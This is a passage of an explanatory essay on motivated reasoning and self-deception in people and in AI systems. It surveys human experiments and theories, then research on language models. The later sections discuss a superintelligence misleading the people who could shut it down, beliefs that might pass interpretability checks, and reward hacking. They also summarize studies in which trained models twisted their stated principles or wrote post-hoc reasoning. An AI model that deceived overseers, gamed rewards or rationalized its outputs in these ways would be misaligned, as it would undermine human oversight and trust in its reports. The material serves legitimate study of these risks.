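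They then tested whether confidence helped contestants persuade. Before the meetings, a computer showed each contestant a randomly drawn ball, which had a 75% chance of being black for those in the top two and a 25% chance for the others. A black ball therefore suggested that a contestant was in the top two, but some people saw a misleading colour by chance. The experimenters could then compare people who had performed equally well but had different beliefs about how well they had done.

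At each meeting, the contestant said one sentence, giving the probability that he or she was in the top two. Contestants could name any number they liked. The listeners, called employers, could earn money by judging correctly. Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised an employer's estimate by about 0.32 points (0.07 to 0.57), or 0.29 when the analysis controlled for the stated number. So employers seem to have picked up on something in the contestants' manner, as Trivers's account requires.

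The benefit was small, though. If each extra point of confidence raises an employer's estimate by 0.32 points, an extra 4.2 points raises it by about 1.3. A longer interview might give a confident person more time to impress the employer, but it would also make it easier for the employer to find out the truth.

The experiment also tried to test whether people deceive themselves to avoid detection. In a third of the sessions, employers first took a three-minute course on spotting lies. If sincere belief is useful because it hides the signs of lying, contestants' private confidence should matter more when employers know those signs. But by chance, very few contestants in these sessions saw a ball of the wrong colour, so Schwardmann and van der Weele could hardly separate confidence from performance. The estimated effect of confidence was negative but not statistically significant, and they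 consider the data hard to interpret. The claim that people deceive themselves to avoid detection therefore has less support than the claim that they become overconfident before trying to persuade others.

Other studies have had similarly uneven results. In *Strategically delusional* (2019), Soldà, Ke and colleagues paid participants either for judging their own test performance accurately or for convincing others that they had done well. Those who expected to persuade others overrated themselves more. When they could look for information about their performance, they also did so in ways that brought them more good news. But Soldà and colleagues found only "suggestive evidence" that the added confidence made participants more persuasive. A working-paper version had claimed this effect without that qualification.

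Scientific American also describes a study in which von Hippel and others followed almost 1,000 Australian schoolboys for two years. Boys who overrated their athletic ability became more popular, but boys who overrated their intelligence did not. The researchers suggest that sport may have mattered more to these teenagers, which is plausible, but they thought of this explanation after seeing the result. Neither kind of overconfidence predicted better mental health or performance, which counts against the older explanations.

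### Debaters with assigned sides

Most of these participants had little practice at persuading. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied people who debate as a serious hobby. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, which covered 19 motions. The organisers assign sides at random and give debaters 15 minutes to prepare. Because the assignment is random, the two sides should hold much the same opinions on average before a debate, unless having to argue for a position changes what debaters believe.

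The debaters answered questions just after preparing and just before speaking. One motion, for example, expressed regret that the European Union had introduced freedom of movement. Debaters estimated the probability that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area, within which people can travel without border checks. They also estimated how likely their side was to win most of the debates in other rooms. They could earn money for accurate estimates. Finally, they divided money between a neutral charity and one that campaigned for free movement.

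Debaters were more likely to believe factual claims that favored their assigned side, and to think that side had the better case. Both shifts were about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is modest compared with the usual differences among debaters. Schwardmann and colleagues estimated the average effect at about 21% of that found in earlier laboratory studies. Hearing the other side's arguments for an hour did not noticeably reduce the effect. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference either, so the debaters probably weren't just saying what suited their side.

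More experienced and more successful debaters shifted less in their beliefs about facts, but just as much in their confidence that their side had the better case. As in the findings on numeracy, skill did not make people immune to motivated reasoning.

The study is relevant to Trivers's account, but it may fit Mercier and Sperber's better. Everyone at a debating competition knows that the speakers did not choose their sides, so a debater who argues against her own opinion isn't lying to anyone, and the judges have no reason to punish her for it. Yet her beliefs still shift toward the side she was assigned. Schwardmann and colleagues found that part of this effect came from debaters working harder on arguments for their own side, apparently without correcting for this when they judged the question. That could happen even if nobody had ever been punished for lying.

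They also found that debaters got higher scores when they happened to agree with the side they had to argue. Perhaps sincere belief made them more convincing, as Trivers would expect. But people also tend to know more arguments for what they already believe, which would help them in a debate even if nobody could tell they were sincere.

### Rationalizing with nobody watching

People also rationalize when there is nobody to persuade or impress. *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of someone who has been playing the computer game Civilization all evening. At ten o'clock he knows he should get ready for bed, but he tells himself that this turn isn't a natural stopping point and that half an hour won't matter.

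The post's other main example is about apologies. When someone is clearly in the wrong, admitting it is often the best way to win people over, but many people instinctively explain why they did nothing wrong, even when this obviously makes things worse. Here there is an audience, but self-deception harms the speaker. The post contrasts this with a case that fits the social account, in which someone stays talking for two hours after promising to pick up his partner at six. He will find it easier to defend the choice if he believes it was justified.

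A defender of the social account can reply that people rehearse for an audience they imagine. The player may have to explain tomorrow why he is tired, and it helps to have an excuse ready that he believes. Schwardmann and van der Weele's experiment gives this reply some support. Just expecting to have to persuade someone made their contestants overconfident, while they were still sitting alone at a computer.

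But the contestants' overconfidence did not depend entirely on having a particular audience to prepare for. In the main experiment, people who didn't know about the interviews overrated their chances by nearly 8 points, and expecting an interview added about 4 more. In the follow-up, the figures were about 4 and 6. A defender could say that people who didn't expect an interview were overconfident because they are used to having an audience in everyday life, but almost any private rationalization can be explained this way, so the reply protects the theory without making it more informative.

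The idea that people who are alone rationalize for an imagined audience could be tested by comparing secrets that others might discover with secrets that nobody could. If people rationalize to prepare for questions, they should do it more over the first kind. A man who is alone for the weekend, with nothing to do the next day, should need fewer excuses for staying up than a man whose wife is asleep next door. Without such evidence, it is reasonable to guess that imagined audiences explain some solitary cases, but that guess is a weak defence of the claim that reputation explains them all.

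The apology example is less damaging, because a habit can evolve if it helps on average, even if it sometimes does harm. For instance, denying fault may have helped often enough when people were beaten for admitting it. But this reply, too, would fit nearly any result unless someone can predict when denial should help.

*Why Motivated Reasoning?* argues that motivated reasoning was never useful and is a by-product of how the brain makes plans. Human brains have changed quickly in recent evolutionary history, so a harmful flaw might not have had time to disappear. *Why Motivated Reasoning?* also acknowledges that finding the same habit in many other mammals would be much better evidence that it is useful than finding it in humans alone.

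### The need for a coherent story

Yong, Li and Kanazawa (2021) offer another explanation, which doesn't depend on an audience. In *Not So Much Rational but Rationalizing*, they propose that people evolved to want a coherent understanding of themselves and the world, even if it is less accurate. When the truth is hard to establish, people can quickly check whether a story is coherent instead, and having a settled story lets them act decisively. The paper cites the psychoanalyst Ernest Jones, who wrote in 1908 that people feel a need to give a "connected, logical, and continuous account" of themselves. It also cites experiments in which people explained why they preferred a product that they mistakenly thought they had chosen.

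This explanation easily accounts for the Civilization player. He thinks of himself as sensible, and sensible people don't stay up playing games when they have decided to go to bed. He can remove the conflict by deciding that half an hour won't matter, whether or not anyone will ever ask him about it. The same explanation may also show why apologizing is so hard, since admitting fault conflicts with the belief that one behaves well.

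However, coherence doesn't explain why the stories people tell themselves are so often flattering. "I stayed up because I have no self-control" is coherent and fits the facts better. Yong and colleagues accept that people choose explanations they prefer as well as those that fit. But that leaves open why people prefer to think well of themselves, and concern for reputation is an obvious candidate. Each account may explain part of what people do.

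The evidence for the coherence account is also thin. Yong and colleagues call their view speculative, especially the claim that only humans rationalize. That claim is hard to test because animals don't state reasons that an experimenter could compare with their behavior. Much of the paper's evidence consists of examples of humans rationalizing. Yong and colleagues admit that such examples are a limited test, since a list of cases where people sought coherence leaves out cases where they didn't.

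### Would a superintelligence need to deceive itself?

The social account applies only where others' opinions matter, deception is likely to be noticed, and lying consciously has disadvantages. Humans have long lived under all three conditions, but a superintelligence might not.

People's beliefs about a superintelligent system would probably matter to it at first, while they could still shut it down, retrain it or refuse it resources. If it had goals they would dislike, it would have a motive to mislead them. It would have less need to persuade anyone if it became powerful enough to ignore what people thought, although other AI systems of similar power might still be worth persuading.

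A superintelligent system is less likely than a person to give itself away when it lies. A person's voice and face can reveal the effort of lying, but a system that communicates in text has neither, and one that speaks aloud need not let its voice rise. But developers may be able to examine an AI system's internal workings, which people cannot do to one another in conversation. If developers could recognise a lie that way, a system that believed the falsehood might pass an inspection that a knowing liar would fail. Whether lying would expose an AI system therefore depends partly on how good people become at inspecting AI.

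The mental effort of lying should matter much less. A system that plans far better than people must already keep track of many hypothetical situations, and a false story would add only one more. Self-deception might still benefit the system if people forgave its honest mistakes more readily than its lies. But that benefit is also doubtful, because developers who discovered a dangerous false belief in a powerful system would want to correct it even if the system was sincere.

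False beliefs could also do more harm to a superintelligence than to a person. Schwardmann and van der Weele's contestants could win €15 by persuading an employer, while overrating themselves only slightly reduced their chance of a €3 prize. If an AI used the same beliefs to talk to people and to plan large projects, its false beliefs would cause mistakes in the projects, so it would usually do better to know the truth and lie about it.

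A superintelligence that met all three conditions still wouldn't necessarily deceive itself. On Trivers's account, people deceive themselves because natural selection favoured ancestors who did, so an AI would need to have gone through a process that similarly favoured false beliefs. Training on human approval might be such a process. If people reward a system for telling them what they want to hear and for sounding sincere, training could favour one that believes what it tells them.

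If the social account is right, human self-deception gives no reason to expect an AI free of these social pressures to distort its beliefs. But the account probably doesn't cover every human case, and such an AI might still share another cause of rationalization, such as a need for coherence.

These findings support no conclusion about goal retention. The debaters' beliefs shifted toward the side they had to defend, but Schwardmann and colleagues found only weak evidence of a change in how the debaters divided money between charities, the study's closest measure of what they valued. A contestant who knew exactly how badly he had done on the intelligence test could still have wanted the €15 and told the employer 90%.

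## Does rationalization depend on how human drives are built?

Even if people deceive themselves because it once helped their reputations, that benefit would not explain how their brains do it. The blogger Scott Alexander compares this to sight in *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*. Animals can see because sight helps them find food and avoid predators, but that doesn't explain how the eye works. He also points out that humans have only about 20,000 genes, most of which do basic jobs such as setting the flexibility of a kidney cell's membrane. Evolution would therefore have trouble building a whole policy of self-serving belief into the brain from scratch, and the bias more plausibly comes from something the brain does anyway.

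Three accounts try to explain what it is about the structure of human drives that makes people rationalize. Each can explain why the man still playing Civilization at ten o'clock tells himself that this turn isn't a natural stopping point, even if he has no one else to convince. If one of them is right, an AI would share this habit only if it had a similar structure.

### Modules and a press secretary

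Evolutionary psychologists study the mind as a product of natural selection, and many of them think it consists of specialized systems, or modules. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, for example, proposed separate modules for reasoning about social exchange and about physical danger. In *Why Everyone Else Is a Hypocrite* (2011), the psychologist Robert Kurzban uses modules to explain why people are inconsistent. He writes that the conscious modules receive the information they need from other modules, "but quite possibly not much beyond that". In his account, one module works like a press secretary and tells other people what "I" think. If that module lacks the relevant information, a person can mislead others sincerely, as a press secretary can when nobody has told her the truth.

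On this view, one system in the player's mind registers that he has to get up early, and another keeps him at the game. The system that puts his reasons into words has no information about what is keeping him there, so it produces a reason that sounds plausible, such as being at an awkward stopping point. This adds detail to von Hippel and Trivers's reply to Bandura that the mind is divided. One part of the player's mind represents that he should be in bed, another represents that he needn't be, and what he says reflects only the second.

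Jerry Fodor, a philosopher known for his own theory of modules, rejected this in a review of *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite* (2011) for the London Review of Books. He accepted that parts of perception are modular. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has measured them, because the visual system doesn't use what the person knows. Thinking usually works differently, because people who believe two things can usually put them together. The player knows that it is ten o'clock and that his alarm will ring at five, so he can work out that he will get at most seven hours' sleep. If one sealed module held the time and another held the alarm, something outside both would have to combine them. Fodor argued that this requires a central executive, which Kurzban wants to do without.

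Experiments on the Wason selection task are also evidence against sealed modules. People see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and have to say which to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other". If the cards include an A, a 3 and a 7, the right choice is the A and the 7, since an A behind the 7 would break the rule. Only 10–20% of people choose correctly, but over 75% solve a version set in a realistic situation. Cosmides and Tooby attribute the improvement to dedicated modules for exchange and danger.

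The psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman and his colleagues gave people 70 such problems, as he reports in Scientific American's *Is General Intelligence Compatible with Evolutionary Psychology?*. People did better when the rules concerned exchange or danger than when they were arbitrary. But people with higher general intelligence were more accurate on every type of problem, which wouldn't be expected if sealed modules alone solved the familiar ones. Cosmides and Tooby accept that people also have an "improvisational" intelligence, but they think it handles only problems that no module covers.

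Barrett and Kurzban, in *Modularity in Cognition* (2006), complain that critics keep attacking Fodor's idea of a module when evolutionary psychologists mean something broader. Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, say that the broader idea is just functional specialization, meaning that different parts of the mind do different jobs. They think the two sides have misunderstood each other for decades. Fodor pictured modules as whatever a central self doesn't control, but a description of the mind's mechanisms contains no central self. They recommend giving up the word "modularity".

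The claim that the mind has specialized parts is much easier to defend than the claim that those parts are sealed off from each other, but it explains less, since any complicated machine has specialized parts. Kurzban's account of the player's excuse requires that a particular piece of information fail to pass between parts, and specialization alone doesn't predict which piece or when. Modularity shows how someone could sincerely give a false reason, but not why the player has trouble adding up his hours of sleep and no trouble adding up his score.

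### Two planners

*Why Motivated Reasoning?* proposes that the conflict in people is between a short-range planner, which looks for whatever will soon bring something pleasant, and a long-range planner, which considers next week, other people's reactions and what the person has learned to call right or wrong. The short-range planner is evolutionarily old, and other animals have it too. General-purpose long-range planning seems to be recent and mostly human.

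In an animal with only the older, short-range planner, the search for something pleasant ends in an action. In a person, the long-range planner can block that action, so the search continues until an output gets past it. At ten o'clock the player's long-range planner favors going to bed, which would end the fun. The short-range planner tries other outputs, including thoughts such as "half an hour won't matter." When one of them satisfies the long-range planner, he goes on playing. The short-range planner doesn't need any concept of deception for this, because an excuse is just one of the things its usual search sometimes turns up in a person. The excuse lets the player act against the goal he would endorse on reflection, which is to be rested tomorrow, rather than protecting that goal.

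The post reaches this model by elimination. If motivated reasoning was never useful, it must be recent, and a harmful trait is unlikely to spread through a whole species unless it comes with something useful. The post suggests that it came with long-range planning, which was both recent and useful. It adds that such faults in the human mind are unsurprising. If less intelligent ancestors could have built a civilization, they would have done so earlier, so modern humans are probably close to the least intelligent creatures that could.

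In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects to the step about recency. He suggests that evolution may not have removed the bias because no workable mutation would do so, just as people never evolved the ability to fly. He also asks how anyone could tell whether a dog or a mouse ever shows this bias. If mice do, the bias is old and the argument by elimination fails, though people might still have two planners.

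Another commenter notes that the model predicts motivated reasoning only where there is some immediate pleasure to protect. Gamblers often think their next lottery ticket is a good bet, and competitors overrate their chances of winning, though these beliefs bring no short-term benefit unless the belief itself is pleasant. The direct evidence for two planners is also rather weak, since it consists mostly of how it feels to make excuses to oneself.

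The model may still be useful for thinking about AI. One reply to the post compares motivated reasoning to reward hacking, in which an AI system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted the score to measure. Both could arise wherever one part of a system generates proposals and another evaluates them, because the first part will tend to find proposals that the second wrongly approves. Children who cover their eyes when scared may be doing something similar, since this stops the warning without removing the danger. If the comparison is right, engineers could produce the same conflict without evolution by having one AI model propose plans and another approve them.

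### Thoughts that seem good

Byrnes's own account, in *Valence & Beliefs*, needs only one planner. He thinks the brain learns about the world by predicting sensory input and correcting itself when a prediction is wrong. It learns what to do, including what to think, through reinforcement learning, which makes choices that lead to reward more likely. He uses "valence" to mean a signal of how good or bad the current thought seems. The brain keeps and develops thoughts with positive valence and drops those with negative valence.

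Reward doesn't directly change what people believe. Nobody keeps expecting to find cash in an empty wallet, however pleasant that would be, because seeing that it's empty corrects the expectation. But people choose where to look, and they can learn only from what they see. Byrnes imagines wanting to believe that socialists tend to be violent. He couldn't just decide to believe it, but he could search for news about violent socialists, read the first 50 stories and avoid thinking about what he was doing. He would then sincerely believe it.

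Alexander gives a similar explanation in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*. If the part of the brain that recognizes lions learned from reward, it would learn not to recognize them, because seeing a lion is unpleasant. Perception must therefore learn in some other way. But turning one's head to check whether a yellowish blob is a lion is an action, and so is opening a budgeting program when one is probably behind on taxes. Reward can teach people to avoid both actions.

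Some of Alexander's readers objected that reward should favor seeing the lion, since being eaten is much worse than being frightened. A good reinforcement learner needs to know whether there is a lion in order to choose the best action. Alexander replied with the example of an investor who checks the price of Bitcoin every day but will never sell. A green arrow makes him feel clever and a red one makes him feel stupid, and misreading them would never hurt him because he won't act on the price. Yet he doesn't start seeing red arrows as green. Something other than reward seems to keep his eyesight accurate, as Byrnes's account requires. The readers' objection still matters for AI, because it suggests that the bias comes from doing reinforcement learning imperfectly and that a better learner might have less of it.

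Valence also affects how people reason about what they have already seen. To work out how to open a coconut, Byrnes says, people keep the open coconut in mind and look for steps that would lead to it. Because that outcome is attractive, the thoughts leading to it are attractive too, and people keep going. To look for flaws in their own design, people have to keep its failure in mind, which is unpleasant, so they tend to give up early or never start. Organizations get around this by asking a separate team to attack the design, because the people on that team want to find a flaw.

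Thinking of reasons to keep playing leads the Civilization player to a conclusion he likes, unlike thinking of reasons to stop. By half past ten he may have thought of several reasons to continue and barely considered the case for bed. He can then weigh the reasons he has in mind fairly and still reach the wrong answer. This would explain the one-sided search through memory that Kunda described. It also explains the lottery example, because imagining a win is pleasant whatever the ticket is worth.

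Worry seems to be a counterexample, since a parent whose child is late home can't stop imagining accidents. Byrnes accepts that it is one, and thinks anxiety holds people's attention involuntarily, much as an itch does, so they keep having thoughts they would otherwise drop.

Byrnes also has to explain why people aren't biased about everything, since few fool themselves about whether they have packed an umbrella. He suggests that they learn over the years to check because they get wet if they are wrong, whereas a mistaken political opinion rarely does its holder much harm. However, the player also suffers for his mistake the very next morning, and may have done so a hundred times, so feedback can't be the whole difference. The player's false belief also gets him another half hour of play, while there is nothing to gain from a false belief about an umbrella. The immediate temptation in the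 two-planner model may therefore be part of the explanation. The two models are mostly compatible, as one commenter on *Why Motivated Reasoning?* observes, and differ mainly on whether evolution would eventually remove the bias.

### Evolved drives and trained objectives

All three accounts fit the player because part of him wants to continue and part of him wants to stop. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, explains why people have such conflicts. Natural selection favors organisms that survive and reproduce, but it gives them many separate mechanisms that stand in for selection rather than one overall measure of success. He calls these mechanisms vicarious selectors, a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the berry can poison it. Pain, hunger, fear and attachment respond to different circumstances,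 and selectors that evolved later, such as the ability to foresee pain, tend to work over longer periods.

Nothing adds all of these drives up. People eat without restraint when hungry, and remember that they want to lose weight when less hungry. Heylighen thinks this inconsistency is useful, because competing motives keep each other from extremes. But it also means people often have something to explain away. If the Civilization player cared only about the game, he would play all night without making excuses.

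Developers don't have to give an AI system hunger or a desire for status. They choose a trained objective, which is the measure that training rewards, such as how often people prefer the system's answers. Training makes behavior that scored well more likely, but it doesn't copy the measure into the system as a goal. Evolution similarly favored people who left descendants, but many people want sex and use contraception. Any tendency that raised the score during training may survive, including several that usually produce the same behavior but can lead to different behavior in some situations.

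Suppose people rate a chatbot's answers and prefer the ones that are correct and agreeable. Training on those ratings could give the chatbot two separate tendencies, one to be correct and one to be agreeable. These don't conflict most of the time, but they do when a user is confidently wrong. The chatbot might then, much like the player, find a poor argument that makes the agreeable answer look correct. A trained system could therefore have the kind of conflict that leads people to rationalize, even without evolved drives.

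To rationalize, a system must produce reasons as well as have conflicting tendencies. A thermostat with two conflicting settings can't rationalize, because it produces no reasons. Any system could settle a conflict without reasons if it gave each tendency a weight and followed the stronger. Motivated reasoning also requires that the reasons affect what the system concludes. A chatbot that works through a problem in words before answering could produce reasons that affect its conclusions.

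### An agent with one utility function

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome. An explicit maximizer calculates the average utility it expects from each action and picks the action with the highest average. Suppose such an agent is playing Civilization at ten o'clock at night. Playing for another half hour has a utility of 2, but it also has an 80% chance of making the agent tired tomorrow, which has a utility of −5. The expected utility of staying up is then 2 − (0.8 × 5), or −2. If going to bed has a utility of 0, the agent goes to bed.

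If the agent somehow persuaded itself that the chance of being tired was only 20%, it would value staying up at 2 − (0.2 × 5), or 1, and would stay up. But the real chance would still be 80%, so it would lose 2 on average. The false belief makes the agent worse off by its own standard, and it has no second planner that needs an excuse. If being tired subtracted only 2, staying up would be worth 0.4, and the agent would stay up without telling itself anything about stopping points. In the same way, an explicit maximizer could keep pursuing a goal that its makers disliked without distorting its beliefs.

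One commenter on *Why Motivated Reasoning?* suggests that the brain may plan by starting from the outcome it wants and working back to whatever would make that outcome likely. This works as long as the desired outcome affects only the choice of action, not the estimated probability of each outcome given that action. Someone who wants both to keep playing and to be fresh tomorrow can't get both by choosing differently. If his brain fails to distinguish what it can control from what it can't, it can reconcile the two wishes by lowering its 80% estimate that he'll be tired if he keeps playing. An explicit maximizer uses the same 80% estimate whatever it wants.

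Another commenter, who designs control systems, argues that no agent escapes this completely. A good temperature controller set to 70°F predicts 70°F, because if it predicted 69 it would already have added more heat. If the heater is too weak, the controller keeps wrongly predicting 70. But as someone replied, a controller that uses predictions to choose a setting has to predict what would happen at several settings, and these predictions can't all be 70. Also, if a controller has no information about its heater's limits, its error comes from that lack of information rather than from motivation.

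An explicit maximizer doesn't usually have a reason to avoid bad news. Information that takes no resources to obtain can't lower its expected utility, because it can ignore the information and act as it would have anyway. It might have a reason to avoid bad news if its utility function values pleasant beliefs in themselves, or if other agents would treat it differently because of what it knows, as in the social account of self-deception.

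Heylighen doubts that a powerful agent of this kind could exist. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns has roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe, and the real world offers far more possibilities. An agent that tried to calculate the utility of everything that could follow from its actions would never finish, so it needs a way to tell what is relevant. Animals solve this problem, known as the frame problem, through their values, which direct their attention to food and threats. Heylighen concludes that evolved "intelligence is inherently value-laden".

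He argues that language models solve the frame problem in a similar way. They learn from human writing what people treat as relevant, and absorb what people value at the same time, so he thinks the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them. He claims that a language model that had to maximize paperclip production would never suggest making paperclips out of people, because nothing in its training would make that a plausible next step.

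The argument does show that an intelligent agent needs some way of deciding what to consider. But chess programs can't search 10⁸⁸ sequences either, and they beat every human by concentrating on moves that look promising for the single purpose of winning. Heylighen would answer that such shortcuts work only for a particular kind of problem. That may be so, but counting sequences doesn't show that a more general shortcut would have to include many values. Attending to what is relevant also differs from attending to what is pleasant. An animal that notices the lion before the flowers sees its surroundings selectively, but in a way that helps it act on the truth. The people Byrnes describes turn to pleasant things to avoid what they dread.

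### Brain-like learners and language-model agents

An AI could also work the way Byrnes thinks the brain does, by learning to predict the world and choosing its thoughts by how good they seem. Byrnes expects any such AI to show at least some motivated reasoning, and he doubts that a practical alternative exists. He argues that if an AI can use its full intelligence and motivation to direct its own thinking and decide what is worth learning, what it wants will influence what it learns. He finds it hard to believe that AIs without this ability, among which he counts the language model GPT-4, will ever do original science as well as people.

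The first half of this dilemma doesn't obviously cover every design. An AI could choose what to think about by how useful the answer would be, as the explicit maximizer does, and would then investigate unwelcome possibilities whenever they mattered. Byrnes could reply that no real system can calculate this exactly, so it would have to learn a rough estimate, which might rate attractive thoughts as useful. The second half looks less secure than it once did. Even Heylighen, who thinks AI agents are still much worse than people at open-ended research, reports that AI has recently produced impressive proofs and disproofs of mathematical conjectures. However, developers now train many language models to reason at length before they answer, so these systems may be starting to direct their own thinking.

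One argument from an online forum is that language-model agents, which are language models connected to tools and set to work on tasks with many steps, would show some motivated reasoning, but less than people do. They learned mainly by predicting text, so they don't choose thoughts for their expected reward, and they have no pride or shame to protect. But people who engage in motivated reasoning wrote much of that text, so the agents would pick up some of the same habits, such as connecting a belief more readily with evidence for it than with evidence against it. Training on human ratings would add a bias toward what the raters wanted to hear, which would bend the agent's reasoning toward other people's wishes more than its own.

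By the same argument, developers could counter rationalization by adding a fixed step in which the agent looks for evidence against any important conclusion. A person can leave a note on her desk as a reminder to do this, but she has to care enough to follow it. But developers might then train the whole agent on its results, and if the extra step lowered its score, the agent would learn to skip the step or do it badly. Rewarding agents for completing long tasks would also make them more like the brain-like learner, because they would learn to prefer whatever lines of thought had led to reward.

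The table shows how much motivated reasoning or rationalization to expect from each kind of AI if a given account of the human bias is correct. Byrnes himself makes the prediction about brain-like learners, and the lowest of the three entries for language-model agents follows the forum argument. The other entries are inferences from the accounts.

| Account | Explicit maximizer | Brain-like reinforcement learner | Language-model agent |
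|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity | None, if the system that chooses also reports the reasons | Likely, if the part that states reasons lacks information about what caused the choice | Likely in its explanations, for the same reason |
| Two planners | None, because there is only one planner | Only if it has a short-range planner and a separate long-range check | Only if one part proposes plans and another approves them |
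| Valence | Little or none, if it chooses thoughts by their usefulness | Some, mainly where mistakes have no quick cost | Less than in people, with some inherited from human text and some from training on ratings |

The accounts agree about the explicit maximizer, but developers don't build today's chatbots that way. Language-model agents are the hardest to predict from theory, because their internal structure comes from training and nobody designs it in detail. Modularity, for instance, predicts false explanations only if whatever produces the explanation lacks access to what produced the answer. Researchers can test this without settling how the human mind works. They can change what influences a model's answer and check whether the reasons it gives change too.

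## Do current AI systems rationalize what they were trained to do?

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained a language model to prefer one kind of answer and instructed it to follow written principles that called for the opposite. As training went on, the model broke the principles more often and wrote more arguments that twisted them to support its answers.

The model's text closely resembles Franklin's reasoning when he talked himself into eating cod. But the model has never been hungry, and it learned to write from people, who often make excuses, so its text could have a different cause from his.

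### Training against written principles

Howe and Carroll used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model with about eight billion parameters, to write out its reasoning and then an answer. For each question, the model wrote 16 responses. Training then made responses like the highest-scoring one more likely and responses like the lowest-scoring one less likely. They repeated this for ten rounds, rewarding or penalizing the reasoning only for its format.

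In the first of five settings, Howe and Carroll rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. The other four settings involved simple choices. They trained one copy of the model to recommend a safe option with a guaranteed middling outcome, and another to recommend a risky option that could turn out better or worse. A third copy learned to recommend an immediate payoff, and a fourth learned to recommend a larger, delayed one.

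Each copy then answered new questions, with a "constitution" in its instructions that listed principles opposed to its training. All five copies followed these principles less as training went on. One was supposed to choose the greatest long-term benefit but took the immediate payoff, writing "I may not even need it in a year". Another argued that writing a racist essay would be good for society, because it would make people angry and so lead to social change.

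To measure this, Howe and Carroll had a larger language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, score the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). The scores rose over training in all five settings. They rose whether training rewarded risky or safe choices, so Llama's original attitude to risk can't explain the result. The two copies started out identical, and each ended up distorting its principles to favor the choices its training had rewarded.

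One of the researchers also rated 50 responses without relying on the judge's scores. The two ratings matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46. Of the other four cases, three differed by two points and one had ratings of 1 and 5. When Howe and Carroll reduced the scale to two categories, genuine (1–2) and motivated (3–5), Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.80 out of a maximum of 1.

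This is good agreement, but all 50 responses came from one round of one setting, the copy that preferred immediate payoffs. The judge was also given the principles, so it could usually detect when the reasoning was leading to a forbidden answer, and it may have labeled some reasoning as motivated partly for that reason. Genuine reasoning declined almost exactly as compliance did, but we would expect that whether or not the judge made this mistake. Howe and Carroll also ran each experiment only once, with about 60 test questions per setting, so small differences between the settings mean little.

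### Does the answer come before the reasons?

Howe and Carroll mostly studied what their model wrote, which can't show whether its stated reasons caused its answers or were rationalizations. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked at what happens inside a model before and after it writes its reasoning.

Mirtaheri and Belkin gave three small models, of four to eight billion parameters, the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint might be an expert's opinion that the answer is A, an earlier reply in which the model had supposedly chosen A, or a tag in the prompt marking A as correct. If the hint changes a model's answer, for example from C to A, they call this motivated reasoning. For their main tests, they kept only cases in which the written reasoning didn't mention the hint.

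Mirtaheri and Belkin then trained probes, which are statistical predictors that take as input a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They used the first probe to predict, from the activations just before the model began its reasoning, whether the hint would change the answer. They scored it by AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random motivated case above a random case of another kind. Guessing would score 50%. The probe scored between 65% and 82%, depending on the model, the questions and the type of hint.

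Another probe used activations from the end of the reasoning to predict, in cases where the model had given the hinted answer, whether it would have given that answer without the hint. This probe did better than GPT-5-nano, a small language model that was given everything the first model had written. A probe that used only activations from before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano on the same task.

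So whatever makes a model follow a hint is partly in place before it writes anything, though the model may not have reached a conclusion by then. The first probe may instead have detected that the model was unsure of the answer and would be easy to sway. This explanation fits the finding that hints changed answers least on algebra problems and most on common-sense questions, where there is often less to calculate.

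Mirtaheri and Belkin also tested whether a probe could identify which answer the hint had favored. In one example, the probe was right 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning, little better than chance in the middle, and right 95% of the time near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. If so, the reasoning may not simply be a defense of a conclusion the model has held throughout.

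Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* that a model's answer can precede its reasoning. They gave five small models yes-or-no questions and used probes to predict the final answers before the models wrote any reasoning. The AUC was above 0.9 on most tasks, but lower on logic problems (0.69 to 0.88), where the models benefited most from writing out their reasoning.

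Cox and colleagues then changed the models' activations to push them toward the opposite answer. This flipped answers more often than equally large pushes in random directions did. One model, asked about the footballer Lionel Messi, normally stated a true premise and answered correctly. When pushed toward the wrong answer, it wrote that Messi was a basketball player, a false premise that supported that answer. In other cases, the models stated correct facts and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them.

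Cox and colleagues kept steering the model's activations while it wrote its final answer, so they may sometimes have changed the answer directly rather than through its reasoning. They also doubt that a model stores anything as specific as "my answer is yes", and think the probes probably detect general concepts such as "implausible". In a model trained to reason at length, they could partly predict the answers but could hardly change them.

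The invented claim about Messi clearly resembles a rationalization, but it's hard to see what goal it would have served. Cox and colleagues point out that settling on an answer early can be efficient. If a model is already confident, working everything out again takes time and adds little. People do this too, as when they know at once that 7 × 8 is 56 and explain it only if asked.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also use "motivated" more broadly than Kunda does. An expert's opinion is evidence, and a model that can't work out the answer may do well to follow it. Leaving the expert out of its explanation is a mistake and a form of rationalization, but it needn't involve a preference for any particular answer.

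These results also complicate the comparison with Kurzban's uninformed press secretary. In two of the three models, the probe could identify the hinted answer at the end of the reasoning more than 86% of the time, so the information was still in the model even though it didn't appear in the explanation.

### Party loyalty and consistency

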